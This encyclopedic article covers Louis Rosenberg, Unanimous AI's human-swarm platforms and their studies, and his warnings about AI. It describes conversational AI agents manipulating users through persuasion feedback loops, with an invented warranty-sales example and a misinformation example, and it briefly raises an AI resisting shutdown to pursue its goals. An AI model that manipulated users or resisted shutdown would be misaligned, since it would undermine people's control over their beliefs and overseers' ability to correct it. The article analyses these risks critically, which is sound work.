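# Louis Rosenberg and Unanimous AI: Human Swarms and the AI Manipulation Problem

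## The company and its first human swarms, 2014 to 2022

Louis Rosenberg is an American engineer and author who founded Unanimous AI in 2014 to help groups of people make better decisions by linking them in real time. By Unanimous AI's account, Rosenberg began his career at the Air Force Research Laboratory in the early 1990s and built the first working augmented reality system there, which let a user handle real and virtual objects together. He then earned a doctorate from Stanford and founded several companies. Immersion (1993) made medical simulators and computer mice that provide touch feedback, and it went public in 1999. Outland Research (2004) developed augmented reality and mobile media, and Google bought it in 2011. Rosenberg has also written and spoken about the dangers of advanced AI since at least 2017, when he gave a talk on the subject at TEDxKC in Kansas City.

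### Bees and crowds

Unanimous AI based its design on swarm intelligence, the decision-making of animal groups whose members react to one another in real time. The main example is a honeybee colony choosing a new home. Hundreds of scouts search about 30 square miles and find dozens of candidate sites. A good site has room for the winter's honey, stays warm in winter and cool in summer, and is near water and pollen. Each scout advertises its site with a "waggle dance", vibrating its body more strongly the better the site seemed. Other scouts respond, support for each site grows or shrinks, and the colony commits once enough bees back one site. Rosenberg (2016), which introduced the company's platform, cites the biologist Thomas Seeley's finding that bees make the best decision more than 80% of the time.

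The wisdom of crowds, an older way of pooling judgment, combines separate answers from many people without discussion. In the standard example, from Francis Galton in 1907, 787 people at a country fair guessed the weight of an ox, and the median guess was very close to the truth because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The classic account requires that people guess independently, as Magoulas (2023) explains in *The wisdom of the crowd versus the power of the swarm*, a master's thesis at Erasmus University Rotterdam.

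Members of a swarm give up that independence, which is risky because people who can see what others think may correct their own mistakes or simply copy the others. Even *Human–machine partnership with artificial intelligence for chest radiograph diagnosis* (Patel, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2019), a study favourable to swarming, cites research showing that social influence can make a crowd less accurate. In an interview with the podcast Voices in AI, Rosenberg answers this concern by distinguishing swarms from herds, in which one frightened sheep runs and the rest follow. He says everyone in a swarm acts at once, so there is no leader to follow. That helps, but people can still copy, because after a second or two everyone can see which way the group is leaning. Experiments are needed to show whether the gain from swarming outweighs the copying.

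### Inside a session

Rosenberg dates the first working system to 2014. Users knew it as UNU, the company later called it Swarm AI, and its papers use the term Artificial Swarm Intelligence.

Participants log in from their own computers. In the medical studies, they were anonymous and could not talk to one another. A question appears with a fixed set of answers arranged around the screen and a puck in the middle. Each person uses a mouse or finger to steer a small magnet that pulls the puck toward the answer they want. The closer the magnet is to the puck's rim, the stronger the pull. Because the puck keeps moving, anyone who stops adjusting their magnet falls behind and loses influence. Pulling toward one answer also holds the puck back from the others, so people can resist an option as well as support one. Most questions take 15 to 60 seconds. If the puck reaches no answer in time, the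 platform records "no consensus". The fixed set of answers is a serious restriction that the company's later conversational swarms don't have.

Rather than simply adding up the pulls, the software compares how each magnet moves with how the others move at every time step, and estimates each person's conviction from the pattern. Someone who holds one direction throughout looks entrenched, someone who moves once looks flexible, and someone who keeps changing looks fickle, and the software weights them accordingly. Shah, Astuto and colleagues (2021) report in *Utilizing a digital swarm intelligence platform to improve consensus among radiologists* that the calculation also uses the size of the group, people's initial preferences and the type of answer on offer. The algorithm is proprietary, so outside researchers can observe its results but can't check the weights.

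When the answers are ranges of numbers, a last step turns the tug-of-war into a single figure. Patel and colleagues give the formula. If $F(i)$ is the pull toward answer $i$ and $v_i$ is the midpoint of that answer's range, then

$$w_i = \frac{F(i)^2}{\sum_a F(a)^2}, \qquad \text{estimate} = \sum_i w_i v_i$$

In one case, the radiologists were split between a 0–5% and a 5–25% chance of pneumonia. The formula, using the midpoints of 2.5% and 15%, returned 11.1%. A pull of roughly three to two toward the higher range would produce that figure, because the formula squares the pulls, which gives weights of nine to four.

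A swarm and a vote can choose different answers, as an invented example shows. Nine colleagues must pick one of three towns for a new office. Four want Ashby, three want Bexley and two want Corran, so a vote picks Ashby. In a swarm, all nine begin by pulling at full strength. The three answers sit at equal angles around the puck, so two units of pull toward each town cancel out, leaving two toward Ashby and one toward Bexley. The puck drifts toward Ashby. The two Corran supporters dislike Ashby and switch to Bexley, which then has five units of pull against Ashby's four. Then two of the Ashby group, who don't much mind either way, let their magnets trail at half strength. That reduces Ashby's pull to three, and the puck ends up at Bexley.

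A ballot that asked for second choices would also have found Bexley. In 2018, Rosenberg and his colleague Gregg Willcox ran an experiment, summarized by Magoulas, that came close to testing whether a swarm does more than a ranked ballot. Each participant had a private payoff for each of three options. Swarms chose the option with the highest total payoff for the group 82% of the time, compared with 63% for a simple vote and about 60% for two methods based on ranked preferences. One plausible reason is that participants can use their magnets to show how much they care, which a ranking leaves out.

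On questions of fact, strength of pull helps only if the people who pull hardest tend to be the ones who know the answer.

### Traders, radiologists and teams

In *“Human Swarming” Amplifies Accuracy and ROI when Forecasting Financial Markets*, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) asked between 7 and 36 active traders a week, for 19 weeks, to predict whether the S&P 500 share index, gold, gold-mining shares and crude oil would be higher or lower three days later. The traders answered a survey alone and then joined a swarm. Individuals were right 56.6% of the time on average, the most popular survey answer 66.2% and the swarm 77.0%.

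The company's best-known figure, that swarming made traders 36% more accurate, comes from this study. It is the relative gain over the average individual. The gain over the most popular survey answer was 16%, or about eight forecasts out of 76 (p = 0.022, so chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 45). Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational Swarm Intelligence amplifies the accuracy of networked groupwise deliberations*, wrongly describe the 36% as a gain "compared to survey aggregation". In a simulation, the swarm's picks returned 13.3% over the 19 weeks and the survey's picks 8.9%, but this financial gain is less certain than the gain in accuracy because it misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.077).

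Three of the four authors worked at Unanimous AI and the fourth at MIT. *Artificial swarm intelligence amplifies accuracy when predicting financial markets* (Rosenberg, Pescetelli and Willcox, 2017) reported an earlier version of the study by much the same team, with a 26% gain over individuals.

The medical work began when Rosenberg approached researchers, arguing, as he told Radiology Today, that it was too early for AI to replace humans. *Artificial Swarm Intelligence employed to Amplify Diagnostic Accuracy in Radiology* (Rosenberg, Willcox and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which eight radiologists judged 50 chest X-rays for pneumonia. They were wrong 27% of the time individually and 18% of the time as a swarm. The claim that swarming cuts diagnostic errors by 33% comes from this result. Four of the paper's six authors were from Unanimous AI and two were from Stanford. The study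 didn't compare the swarm with a group vote, so it can't show whether swarming was more accurate than voting.

The follow-up by Patel and colleagues, again a joint project of the company and university radiologists, did compare the swarms with a majority vote. Thirteen radiologists from Stanford and Duke worked in two groups, each reading the same 50 X-rays. Individuals got 76% right, a majority vote 80% and the swarms 84%. In each group, the swarm got only two or three more X-rays right than a majority vote. This advantage was statistically significant only when the researchers pooled the two groups, which counts every X-ray twice. They concede that 50 cases is a very small test and that a task this simple may not need a swarm platform. A newer image-reading program, CheXMax, scored 82% on its own. Accuracy was highest, at just over 90%, when CheXMax handled the cases it rated clearly and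 the swarm handled the 20 doubtful ones.

At California Polytechnic State University (Cal Poly), Askay, Metcalf and colleagues studied 61 teams of three to six people for *Amplifying the Social Intelligence of Teams Through Human Swarming*. The teams took Reading the Mind in the Eyes, a test of social perceptiveness that asks people to identify emotions from photographs of eyes. People working alone got 31.5% of items wrong, while teams got 25.9% wrong when they voted and 15.3% when they swarmed. Three of the paper's five authors were Cal Poly academics. The other two were Willcox and Rosenberg, who had once taught at Cal Poly, according to the university's *Professors Partner with Artificial Intelligence Pioneer to Publish Innovative Research*.

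| Correct answers | Alone | Group vote | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market forecasts, Schumann and colleagues | 56.6% | 66.2% | 77.0% |
| Chest X-rays, Rosenberg and colleagues | 73% | not reported | 82% |
| Chest X-rays, Patel and colleagues | 76% | 80% | 84% |
| Social perceptiveness, Askay and colleagues | 68.5% | 74.1% | 84.7% |

In the studies that compared a swarm with a vote, the vote achieved between a third and a half of the swarm's gain over individuals, and a vote requires only a survey. The rest of the gain is still worth having if it is real. The main reason for doubt is that the traders and radiologists answered alone before they swarmed, so they saw every question a second time in the swarm but not in the vote. A second look has some value on its own. Magoulas describes research in which the average of one person's successive guesses was closer to the truth than any single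 guess. A second private vote would have separated the effect of a second look from the effect of swarming, but neither the trader study nor the X-ray studies included one.

As far as the published record shows, no independent group has repeated the trader, pneumonia or Cal Poly experiments. Shah and colleagues came closest. All of them worked at the University of California, San Francisco, and the company's part was to give them free access to the platform. Three senior radiologists and five trainees looked for damage to the meniscus, a cartilage in the knee, on 36 scans, first alone and then, at least 15 days later, as swarms. The researchers measured agreement with what surgeons had found, using a score called kappa (0 means no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement). The senior radiologists scored 0.11 by majority vote and 0.34 as a swarm, and the trainees scored 0.07 and 0.37.

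Those are large differences from a low base. The trainees' majority vote recognized none of the 15 healthy knees, and their swarm recognized five. The swarm of senior radiologists also beat the answer of whichever member felt most confident (0.19), so its members were probably doing more than deferring to that person. But the authors acknowledge that the sample was too small for the improvement over a majority vote to be statistically significant.

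Magoulas tested a later version of the product, in which people move a slider while watching everyone else's. The company again supplied the platform. Forty-eight friends, relatives and acquaintances estimated ten percentages, such as the share of humanity once under British rule. The swarm's average was closer to the truth on five questions, further away on four and level on one. Three of the improvements were statistically significant, but none of the losses were. The results are mildly encouraging for swarming, but fall well short of the results in the company's own studies.

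Large swarms are also hard to organize because everyone must be present at the same time. *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd* (2026), a paper on swarms of language models, cites the cost of recruiting, paying and coordinating hundreds or thousands of people.

### Forecasts in public

People mostly learned of the technology through its predictions about sports, awards and elections, rather than through these papers. Rosenberg defended the predictions as a measure of intelligence that anyone can verify. They were also good advertising for the firm, which by about 2018 was selling consumer research to companies such as CNN, eBay and Boeing.

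The most famous forecast was for the 2016 Kentucky Derby. A swarm of racing fans named the first four horses in the right order, and the press reported that a $20 bet on the result paid about $11,000. In the same year, swarms kept forecasting that Donald Trump would win the Republican nomination while polls still made it look unlikely. When asked who *should* be the nominee, they chose John Kasich. For the 2018 Oscars, Rosenberg said, a swarm of 50 film fans got 94% of the awards right, against about 75% for the average professional critic, although most of the fans had seen fewer than a third of the nominated films.

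Failed forecasts are much harder to find than successful ones. Unanimous AI's *Day Traders tap Collective Wisdom with A.I* names only successes, at the Oscars, the Super Bowl, the Stanley Cup and the Derby. Unanimous AI's *Swarm Bets on MLB for 38% ROI* reports a profit on baseball. There seems to be no public tally of all the company's forecasts.

We can't work out how accurate swarms are from their successes alone, because accuracy is the number of correct predictions divided by the number of attempts. Someone who flipped a coon for each of 100 matches would call about 50 of them correctly, and could publish those as an impressive list. The problem is worse for the Derby bet, which paid about 550 times the stake. A single win at those odds might reflect skill or luck, and to tell which, we would need to know how many similar bets lost.

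When the company's researchers published a complete set of predictions, they included the misses. In one Super Bowl study that Magoulas reviews, a swarm of 29 fans got 13 of 19 bets right, while a survey of 469 fans got nine right. If each bet had a 50% chance of being right, random guessing would do at least as well as the swarm about one time in twelve. For college football, *Fortytwo* (2025) cites a result of 70% for a swarm of 75 fans and 50% for the fans individually. In English Premier League football, swarms predicted 72% of 50 matches correctly and individuals 55%. Rosenberg described this to Voices in AI as a "131% amplification of intelligence", but 72 is 131% of 55, so the improvement was 31%.

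Betting odds are harder to beat than individual fans because they already pool the judgment of many people with money at stake. The company's researchers tested swarms against the odds in basketball and ice hockey. Over 238 basketball games, the swarm outpredicted the odds by 5%, and in hockey its picks turned a hypothetical $100 into $270 over 20 weeks. These results are better evidence than the Derby because they cover a run of games and use a harder benchmark, but the company was again testing its own product.

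## The warnings, from alien minds to AI that talks people into things

While his company was linking people into swarms, Rosenberg was also writing about machines that might outthink them. *Reading Humanity*, an early essay, appeared in Futurism in April 2016, a month after Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go master Lee Sedol four games to one. Rosenberg asks readers to imagine an alien who lands in Times Square with a Go board after years of studying how people play. The match would be unfair because the humans would have had no chance to study the alien. He argues that AlphaGo had the same advantage, since it trained on 30 million moves by expert players and could predict a human's next move 57% of the time. In his view, it hadn't really learned Go, but instead "it learned to play us". He thinks someone who could predict people that well in business or politics could build an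 empire, and that moving from Go to those fields is "just a matter of implementation".

AlphaGo turned out to be a poor example. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself and won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee. So a program didn't need to study people to beat them at Go. Go is also very different from negotiation, because both players see the whole board, whereas negotiators hide what they want. But the worry doesn't rest on Go, because persuading people does depend on knowing what they are like.

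*Are we destined to be out-played by A.I.?* (Rosenberg, July 2016) expanded the essay and proposed a remedy, linking people into a "hive mind" that could keep ahead of the machines. In his TEDxKC talk of August 2017, by Unanimous AI's account, Rosenberg told more than 4,000 people that an alien intelligence was on its way, and that it would come from a research lab rather than from space. Startland News quoted him as saying that it would have its own values and interests, and that "we have no reason to believe it will be friendly". The expanded essay and the talk both end by recommending the kind of system his company sells. That doesn't make the warning wrong, but it is a good reason to judge the warning separately from the remedy.

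### The arrival mind paradox

Rosenberg turned the idea of AI as an alien mind into a picture book for adults, *Arrival Mind*, in October 2020. In his earlier graphic novel *Upgrade* (2012), an AI-powered virtual world destroys humanity. Jessica Nelson-Tyers's review, also titled *Arrival Mind*, describes just over two hundred words of rhyme, with Anastasia Khmelevska's drawings of people trying and failing to shut down their creation. The book's central idea is in two lines: "We should have feared the arrival near / Just like an arrival far."

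He made the case in prose in a 2022 essay for VentureBeat, a technology news site, and again in November 2023 for Imagining the Digital Future, a research centre at Elon University. Set out as premises, it runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers will build an AI at least as intelligent as a person, with a will of its own.
2. Its mind will be profoundly unlike ours, so we can't assume that it will share our values.
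3. Like every intelligent species we know, it will put its own interests first.
4. It will know our habits and weaknesses from the day it arrives, because we will have spent decades training AI systems on human behaviour.
5. It will talk, smile and laugh like us, and we will think of it as our own creation, so we will fear it less than we would fear a starship.

Rosenberg concludes that an alien mind born on Earth is more dangerous than one from space, although we fear it less. He calls this the "arrival mind paradox".

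He supports the second premise by arguing that nobody writes an AI's mind out as rules. Engineers feed data into a simple algorithm, which makes millions of tiny adjustments to its own settings until intelligence emerges, and the result is too complex for anyone to understand. He adds that human data doesn't make the result human, because we are training AI "to know humans, not to be human". A detective who has studied burglars for thirty years can predict what a burglar will do without wanting to steal anything. It's fair to say that knowing people doesn't require sharing their motives, but a language model learns by producing human text, which is closer to imitation than what the detective does, so it may pick up some human ways of thinking along with the facts. Rosenberg asserts that it won't pick up human values, but he gives little argument for this.

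The third premise is weaker. The intelligent species we know evolved by natural selection, which weeds out animals that neglect their own survival. Developers choose what to reward in an AI, and they don't have to reward self-interest. AI safety researchers usually give a better reason for worry, which is that almost any goal is easier to reach if the system stays switched on and gathers resources. An AI might therefore resist shutdown even without a survival instinct, and Rosenberg's argument could use that reason instead of the comparison with animals.

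The main objection to the analogy is that people make AI. *X-Risks and S-Risks From Alien Invasion* (2025), a blog post, calls the comparison flawed because humans will have chances to shape AI but not an alien civilization. AI also doesn't have to arrive all at once, as a starship would, because developers release one version after another and can study each before building the next. The post still argues that the analogy is worth exploring because it makes people spell out what they are afraid of. Many of the dangers the post lists come from the way humans treat other species, such as destroying habitats for resources or doing harm through indifference, and an AI could do similar harm without hating anyone.

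Rosenberg's partial reply is that researchers will try hard to build in safeguards, but we can't assume these will be enough. In 2016 he went further and told people who trusted in controls that the technology was already dangerous. Still, the objection to the analogy seems right, because being able to train and test a mind before relying on it is a large advantage over meeting a stranger. How much safer this makes AI depends on how well the training works. Training is imperfect so far, and we can't judge how well it works by comparing AI with a spaceship.

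### Superintelligent and sentient by 2040?

In the 2023 essay, Rosenberg forecast that AI would probably be both superintelligent and sentient by 2040. He defines superintelligence as outdoing humans in nearly every cognitive ability, including creativity and intuition, and sentience as a sense of self that gives the system subjective experiences and the ability to pursue a will of its own. He expected the necessary advances to come from new architectures rather than larger versions of the language models of 2023.

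Rosenberg found attention schema theory, from the Princeton neuroscientist Michael Graziano, the most promising guide. Our ancestors needed to judge whether a lion in the grass was attending to them or to a deer, so their brains learned to model the lion's attention and to treat the lion as a creature with intentions. On this theory, the brain keeps a similar model of its own shifting attention and personifies that too, which creates the impression of a self. Rosenberg thinks engineers could build the same structure into a machine.

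With thirteen years left, the forecast of superintelligence looks quite plausible. AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. AI is much closer to superiority on nearly every front than most people expected in 2023, though it isn't there yet. Sentience is harder to judge, because there is no agreed test for subjective experience and an AI trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. Rosenberg's definition also ties experience to having a will, but the danger comes only from the will, since a system that skilfully pursued a harmful goal would be just as hard to stop if it felt nothing.

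Rosenberg thinks many people refuse to face this prospect. In *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk* (VentureBeat, late 2025), he argues that talk of "AI slop" and of a bubble is a defence mechanism, the first stage of grief at the loss of our "cognitive supremacy". In *Heavens! Are You an AI Denialist?* (Mind Matters, 2026), Richard Stevens, a fellow of the Discovery Institute, responds to a version of the essay published by Big Think. He complains that Rosenberg names no deniers and "poisons the well" by diagnosing critics instead of answering them. Stevens is right to object to the diagnosis, because a person's motive for believing something has no bearing on whether it is true. But Rosenberg was right that progress hadn't stalled. Whether AI companies are overpriced is a separate question, since the internet kept growing after internet shares crashed in 2000.

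### The manipulation problem

Rosenberg is now better known for a warning that requires far weaker assumptions. The AI only has to hold a conversation on behalf of someone who wants to change the listener's mind. It doesn't have to be sentient, be smarter than us in general, or have aims of its own.

Rosenberg (2023), in *The Manipulation Problem*, set this out for a workshop on generative AI in April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. What is at stake is epistemic agency, a person's control over their own beliefs. Rosenberg argues that democracy suffers when citizens lose it, because those in power can then spread propaganda more easily. Mass media have weakened epistemic agency for generations, and social media made things worse by aiming messages at particular groups. Conversational AI adds the ability to respond to one person in the middle of an exchange, in four steps:

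1. Influence the user.
2. Sense the user's reaction.
3. Adjust the tactics to persuade more effectively.
4. Repeat, so that the influence gradually grows.

As Rosenberg remarks, people usually just call this a conversation. To explain why it worries him when a machine does it, he turns to control theory, the branch of engineering that studies how to steer a system toward a goal. His example is a thermostat. The homeowner sets a temperature, a thermometer measures the actual one, and the controller acts on the difference, which engineers call the error:

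$$\text{error} = \text{goal} - \text{measurement}$$

If a thermostat's goal is 20°C and the house is at 17°C, the error is 3 degrees and the heating comes on. As the house warms, the error shrinks and the heating goes off. In Rosenberg's version, a person takes the place of the house, and a corporate sponsor or a government sets the goal.

In an invented example, a shop's voice assistant is trying to sell a five-year warranty to someone buying a washing machine. It estimates from the customer's tone that a sale is 30% likely, and mentions the cost of repairs. When the customer says he fixes things himself, the estimate drops to 20%, so the assistant asks instead who lives in the flat below. The customer pauses, then asks whether the warranty covers water damage. The estimate rises to 55%, so the assistant keeps talking about leaks.

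| Part of the loop | Heating a house | Selling the warranty |
|---|---|---|
| System | The house | The customer |
| Goal | 20°C | A certain sale (100%) |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Microphone, plus software that interprets the replies |
| Measured behaviour | 17°C | Signs of a 30% chance of a sale |
| Error | 3 degrees | 70 percentage points |
| Controller | Thermostat | The AI agent |
| Influence | Heat | The next argument |

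The thermostat comparison shows what such a system would need, but it makes the job look easier than it is. A thermometer measures temperature directly, whereas a customer's words are only a rough sign of what he thinks, and he may just be polite. Heat reliably warms a house, but a sales agent can't be sure which way an argument will push a customer, and a bad argument may end the conversation. Customers can also notice what is going on and walk away. The diagram shows that a persuasive feedback loop is possible, but only experiments can show how well one works.

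The loop itself doesn't make something manipulation, either. A good tutor explains, watches the student's face, tries another explanation and repeats. Rosenberg's examples seem objectionable because the goal belongs to someone else and the listener doesn't know it. The four steps mention neither condition, which causes problems when he proposes rules.

Personal data makes the loop more effective. In *Conversational Agents*, a later guide to the same risks, Rosenberg imagines an agent spreading misinformation about a political candidate. It speaks casually and emotionally to one voter and formally and logically to another, based on which style their stored data suggest will work. When a voter resists, the agent judges whether the resistance is factual or emotional and picks a counterargument to match.

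### Three objections

Some people told Rosenberg that systems like ChatGPT were safe because they used text. In his 2023 paper, he replied that the industry was already moving to real-time voice and to lifelike simulated faces, which he calls virtual spokespeople. This prediction about products doesn't address how dangerous text is. He could have used his own model to give a stronger answer, because a typed reply is also a reaction that an agent can measure and respond to.

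A second objection is that human salespeople already read their customers and adjust. Rosenberg replies that AI will be far more perceptive. He cites research on software that detects micro-expressions too slight for people to notice, and on reading emotion from pupil size and faint changes in facial colour. AI could also record what works on each person, whether facts, emotional appeals or playing on insecurities, and so get better at persuading them over the years.

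In the 2025 VentureBeat article *Like it or not, AI is learning how to influence you*, he adds that the encounter would be lopsided. Customers can usually get some sense of a human seller's motives and honesty, but they can learn nothing from an AI agent's smile, and its designers could choose its voice, age and face to suit each customer. The record-keeping is the most convincing part of this reply. Software that spots a twitch in someone's face may not know what they feel, let alone what would change their mind. But a company can log which appeals worked on them last time without inferring their feelings, and it could keep such logs on millions of people.

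Others doubted that AI would persuade as well as people do. Rosenberg answers that companies will train it on sales tactics and psychology, and that AI can already be strategic. His evidence is DeepNash, a DeepMind program that in 2022 learned to bluff human players in a board game, sacrificing pieces to win later. Like the AlphaGo example, this is weak evidence, because a program that can bluff under fixed rules may still be unable to talk a stranger into a purchase. His later guide cites a persuasion experiment, which is much better evidence.

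### Glasses and earbuds

By 2026 Rosenberg's main concern was AI that people wear. His VentureBeat essay that year describes glasses, pendants, pins and earbuds that see and hear what the wearer does and whisper advice without being asked. Rosenberg expects people to adopt them quickly, because anyone without one will feel at a disadvantage. Companies were working on such products. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had confirmed plans for an AI device, and that Apple was said to be in the early stages of developing a wearable the size of its AirTag tracking tag.

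Rosenberg argues that regulators misjudge wearable AI devices because they think of AI as a tool. In a January 2026 essay, he gives his fullest account of how a tool differs from what he calls a prosthetic (Rosenberg, 2026). A tool takes in a person's effort and amplifies it, as a bicycle does, and the person stays in control. A prosthetic also takes input from the person, by watching and listening, but its output feeds back into that person's thinking, creating a loop. Steve Jobs called the computer a "bicycle of the mind", but with a wearable AI, Rosenberg says, it is no longer clear whether the user, the agent or the company behind it is steering.

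The word "prosthetic" is a little misleading, because a chatbot on a laptop can create the same loop without being worn. Wearing the device gives the agent more to work with, since it can see the shop window its user has stopped at, detect who else is there and choose when to speak. The wearer will also have some trust in a voice that has been right about train times and people's names all week, and may not notice when it starts working for a sponsor.

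Glasses can also change what people see. *AI-Powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a sports fan who passes someone wearing his team's jersey, with an advertisement on it for a bar a few blocks ahead. The passer-by isn't real, and other people on the street may see something different. Rosenberg's early Air Force research helps explain why such an illusion might work. Someone who pokes soft mud with a walking stick feels the mud at the tip, although the pressure is in the hand, because the brain projects the sensation into the world. The brain can do the same with virtual objects if they behave consistently. High visual quality isn't necessary, but in his studies a mismatch of only 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could spoil the effect.

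### The rules he proposes

Rosenberg has called for regulation throughout, but the rules he proposes have changed from one essay to the next. The table compares five sets, including one he wrote for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in July 2023.

| | Feedback loops | Data about the user | Sponsored speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop paper, April 2023 | Ban "closing the loop" around users for persuasive purposes | For example, bar platforms from tracking emotional reactions in real time through voice, face or other biometrics | No rule |
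| CEPA, July 2023 | Ban the use of real-time human feedback for persuasive purposes | Bar the use of verbal and emotional reactions to target users | No rule |
| VentureBeat, 2025 | Ban loops in which agents optimize their persuasiveness | No access to personal data that could help sway the user | Agents must state their objectives up front |
| VentureBeat, 2026 | No control loops around users | No rule | Agents must tell users whenever they switch to promoting something for a third party |
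| Essay of January 2026 | No loops that talk users into anything they didn't explicitly ask for help with; even then, only for medical, health and educational uses, opt-in and case by case | No rule | Agents must disclose all third-party content, or "even better", a complete ban on conversational advertising |

*Conversational Agents* suggests a ban on storing data about which tactics work on which user. In the augmented reality chapter, Rosenberg proposes that virtual product placements glow or shimmer so that nobody mistakes them for real objects, and that virtual spokespeople look distinct from real people and name their sponsor. In 2023, the alien argument led him to call for a ban on research that pushes AI toward sentience, and for humans in the loop in all critical decisions.

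Rosenberg filed a patent application for conversational advertising in 2005. In 2025 he wrote that he was "not a fan of overly aggressive regulation" and wanted narrow restrictions, but by January 2026 he preferred to outlaw conversational advertising altogether.

These differences affect what a ban would cover. Taken literally, the 2026 VentureBeat rule against control loops would cover a language tutor that slows down when a student sounds lost, because any conversation can be a loop according to the 2023 paper. Limiting the ban to persuasion would exempt the tutor, but a regulator would then have to establish what an agent is for, and a company can always describe selling as helping. The January 2026 essay tries to solve this by basing the rule on what the user requested. That is a better test, but many requests are vague. For example, someone who asks for help choosing a phone has arguably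 asked for some persuasion.

A ban on emotion tracking would be easier to enforce, because inspectors could check whether camera and microphone data feed into the agent's choice of tactics. But the agent could still respond to the user's words, which may be most of what it needs. Disclosure would also leave the persuasion in place, but it would reveal the hidden goal, and a listener who knows that a car company is paying for the advice can discount it. The ban on conversational advertising has the clearest boundary, since advertising involves a payment. It wouldn't cover an assistant that promotes its own company's products, and it might not cover government propaganda, although Rosenberg has warned about state actors since the 2023 paper.

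## Large group conversations linked by AI agents, 2023 to 2026

While Rosenberg was warning that conversational AI would manipulate people individually, his company began using language models to help people talk to one another. Its first technology, Swarm AI, only let groups choose from a fixed set of answers. In 2023 Unanimous AI introduced the conversational swarm, in which AI agents link many small discussions into one large one. The company calls this technology Hyperchat AI and sells it on its Thinkscape platform.

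Large groups can't simply meet in one chat room. In a one-hour meeting, five people can each speak for 12 minutes, but 400 people would get only nine seconds each. According to research cited in *Collective Superintelligence* (Rosenberg, 2025), discussions work best with four to seven people. With ten or twelve, the discussion becomes a series of monologues, and with more than 15 or 20, it becomes one person presenting to the rest.

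Unanimous AI's method for linking large group conversations is modelled on fish schools. A fish uses its lateral line, an organ along its side, to detect small pressure changes as nearby fish turn or speed up, and it adjusts its course to theirs. Each of those neighbours reacts to a slightly different set of fish, so when a few fish turn away from a predator, the turn spreads to thousands that never noticed the predator. People can't copy this directly because they can't follow two conversations at once, so Unanimous AI puts them in separate small rooms and has AI agents carry points between the rooms.

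### One argument in 80 rooms

Suppose a hospital asks 400 staff how to shorten waiting times at a clinic. The software splits them into 80 rooms of five, each with a surrogate agent. In one room, a receptionist says many patients turn up without their blood test results, so the doctors have to rebook them. She suggests doing the tests a week earlier.

According to *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023), a language model periodically reads the latest batch of messages and picks out new suggestions, reasons for and against earlier ones, and how strongly each person seems to feel. The receptionist's suggestion and her reason go into a shared database.

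In the first version, the point then went to a neighbouring room. *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, by Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues, explains that later versions can send it to any room. The software looks for a room that hasn't received an outside point for a while, and picks the point most likely to challenge what people there have been discussing. For example, if everyone in a room wants to hire more doctors, the surrogate agent there might remark in ordinary chat that missing blood tests may be causing the delays. A nurse might agree while a technician objects that the laboratory is already full on Mondays, and the software can then send that objection to another room.

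Meanwhile, the software tracks support. In the 2023 version, a language model scored each person's view of each option from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour), updating the scores after every five messages or within 15 seconds of a new one. Anyone who hadn't mentioned an option scored 0 for it. If $s_{ij}$ is person $i$'s score for option $j$ and there are $N$ people, the group's support for the option is

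$$\text{support}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_{ij}$$

The option with the highest support at the end wins. If 100 of the 400 staff score +3 for earlier blood tests and 250 score +1 for more doctors, the blood tests win by 0.75 to 0.625 on average, although fewer people back them. Strength of feeling counts, as it does with the magnets in Swarm AI, but here a language model infers it from what people type. Blunt writers may therefore count for more than polite ones, and a person who agrees silently adds nothing to an option's support.

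The small rooms limit the influence of a forceful speaker or a senior manager, who can dominate only four colleagues directly. They also give the discussion 80 starting points instead of one. But the software's choice of which points to pass on matters a great deal. In the brainstorming study, surrogate agents passed on points every 30 to 60 seconds, so a room would hear 12 to 24 outside points in a 12-minute session. Most of what people say in the other 79 rooms will never reach it.

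The system can collect opinions quickly. In the 2023 study, 81 Republican voters in 15 rooms discussed which of six presidential candidates the American public would support most. In six minutes they produced 410 reasons for and against them, and settled on Ron DeSantis. Rosenberg and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which groups of 48 wrote 51% more on Thinkscape than in an ordinary chat room, with a smaller gap between the most and least talkative members. These studies show that people take part, but they don't show that the groups reach better answers.

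### Football teams, gumballs and basketball

Rosenberg and colleagues measured accuracy using fantasy football, in which people pick a team of real players and score points for how those players perform. The study ran for 11 weeks of the 2023–24 American football season, with 25 to 30 fans each week. They had a budget of $32,500 for five positions and a choice of five players at each, so an expensive quarterback might leave too little for a good receiver. Each fan first chose a team alone in a survey. The fans then met on Thinkscape, where they had four minutes to agree on a player for each position.

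The conversational swarm's teams averaged 86.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the median individual (p = 0.020) and 74.2 for a team made up of the most popular survey picks (p < 0.001). The swarm beat about 66% of the individual teams and did better than the median individual in eight of the 11 weeks.

The most popular picks, meant to represent the wisdom of crowds, did worse than the median individual, so beating them isn't much of an achievement. The budget may explain why they did badly. Someone who picks a cheap quarterback is often saving money for a star elsewhere, but the most popular picks at each position come from different people with different plans. In two of the weeks, the most popular picks went over budget and the researchers had to replace some of them. A fairer test would have let the fans vote on complete teams that individuals had submitted.

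The gain of 9.6 points over the median individual is more impressive. But the fans deliberated after answering alone, so they considered every choice twice, as the traders and radiologists did in the Swarm AI studies. The study also had no comparison groups of five talking without surrogate agents, so small-group discussion alone might have produced the whole gain. None of the Thinkscape studies described here made that comparison, although the links between rooms are what set the technology apart.

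In *Towards Collective Superintelligence, a pilot study*, Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann (2023) tested a much larger group, but in only one trial. They showed 241 people a photograph of a jar holding about 660 gumballs and asked them to choose among ten possible totals, once in a survey and once on Thinkscape. The average individual was off by 55%, OpenAI's GPT-4 by 42%, the mean of the survey answers by 25%, and the conversational swarm by 12%.

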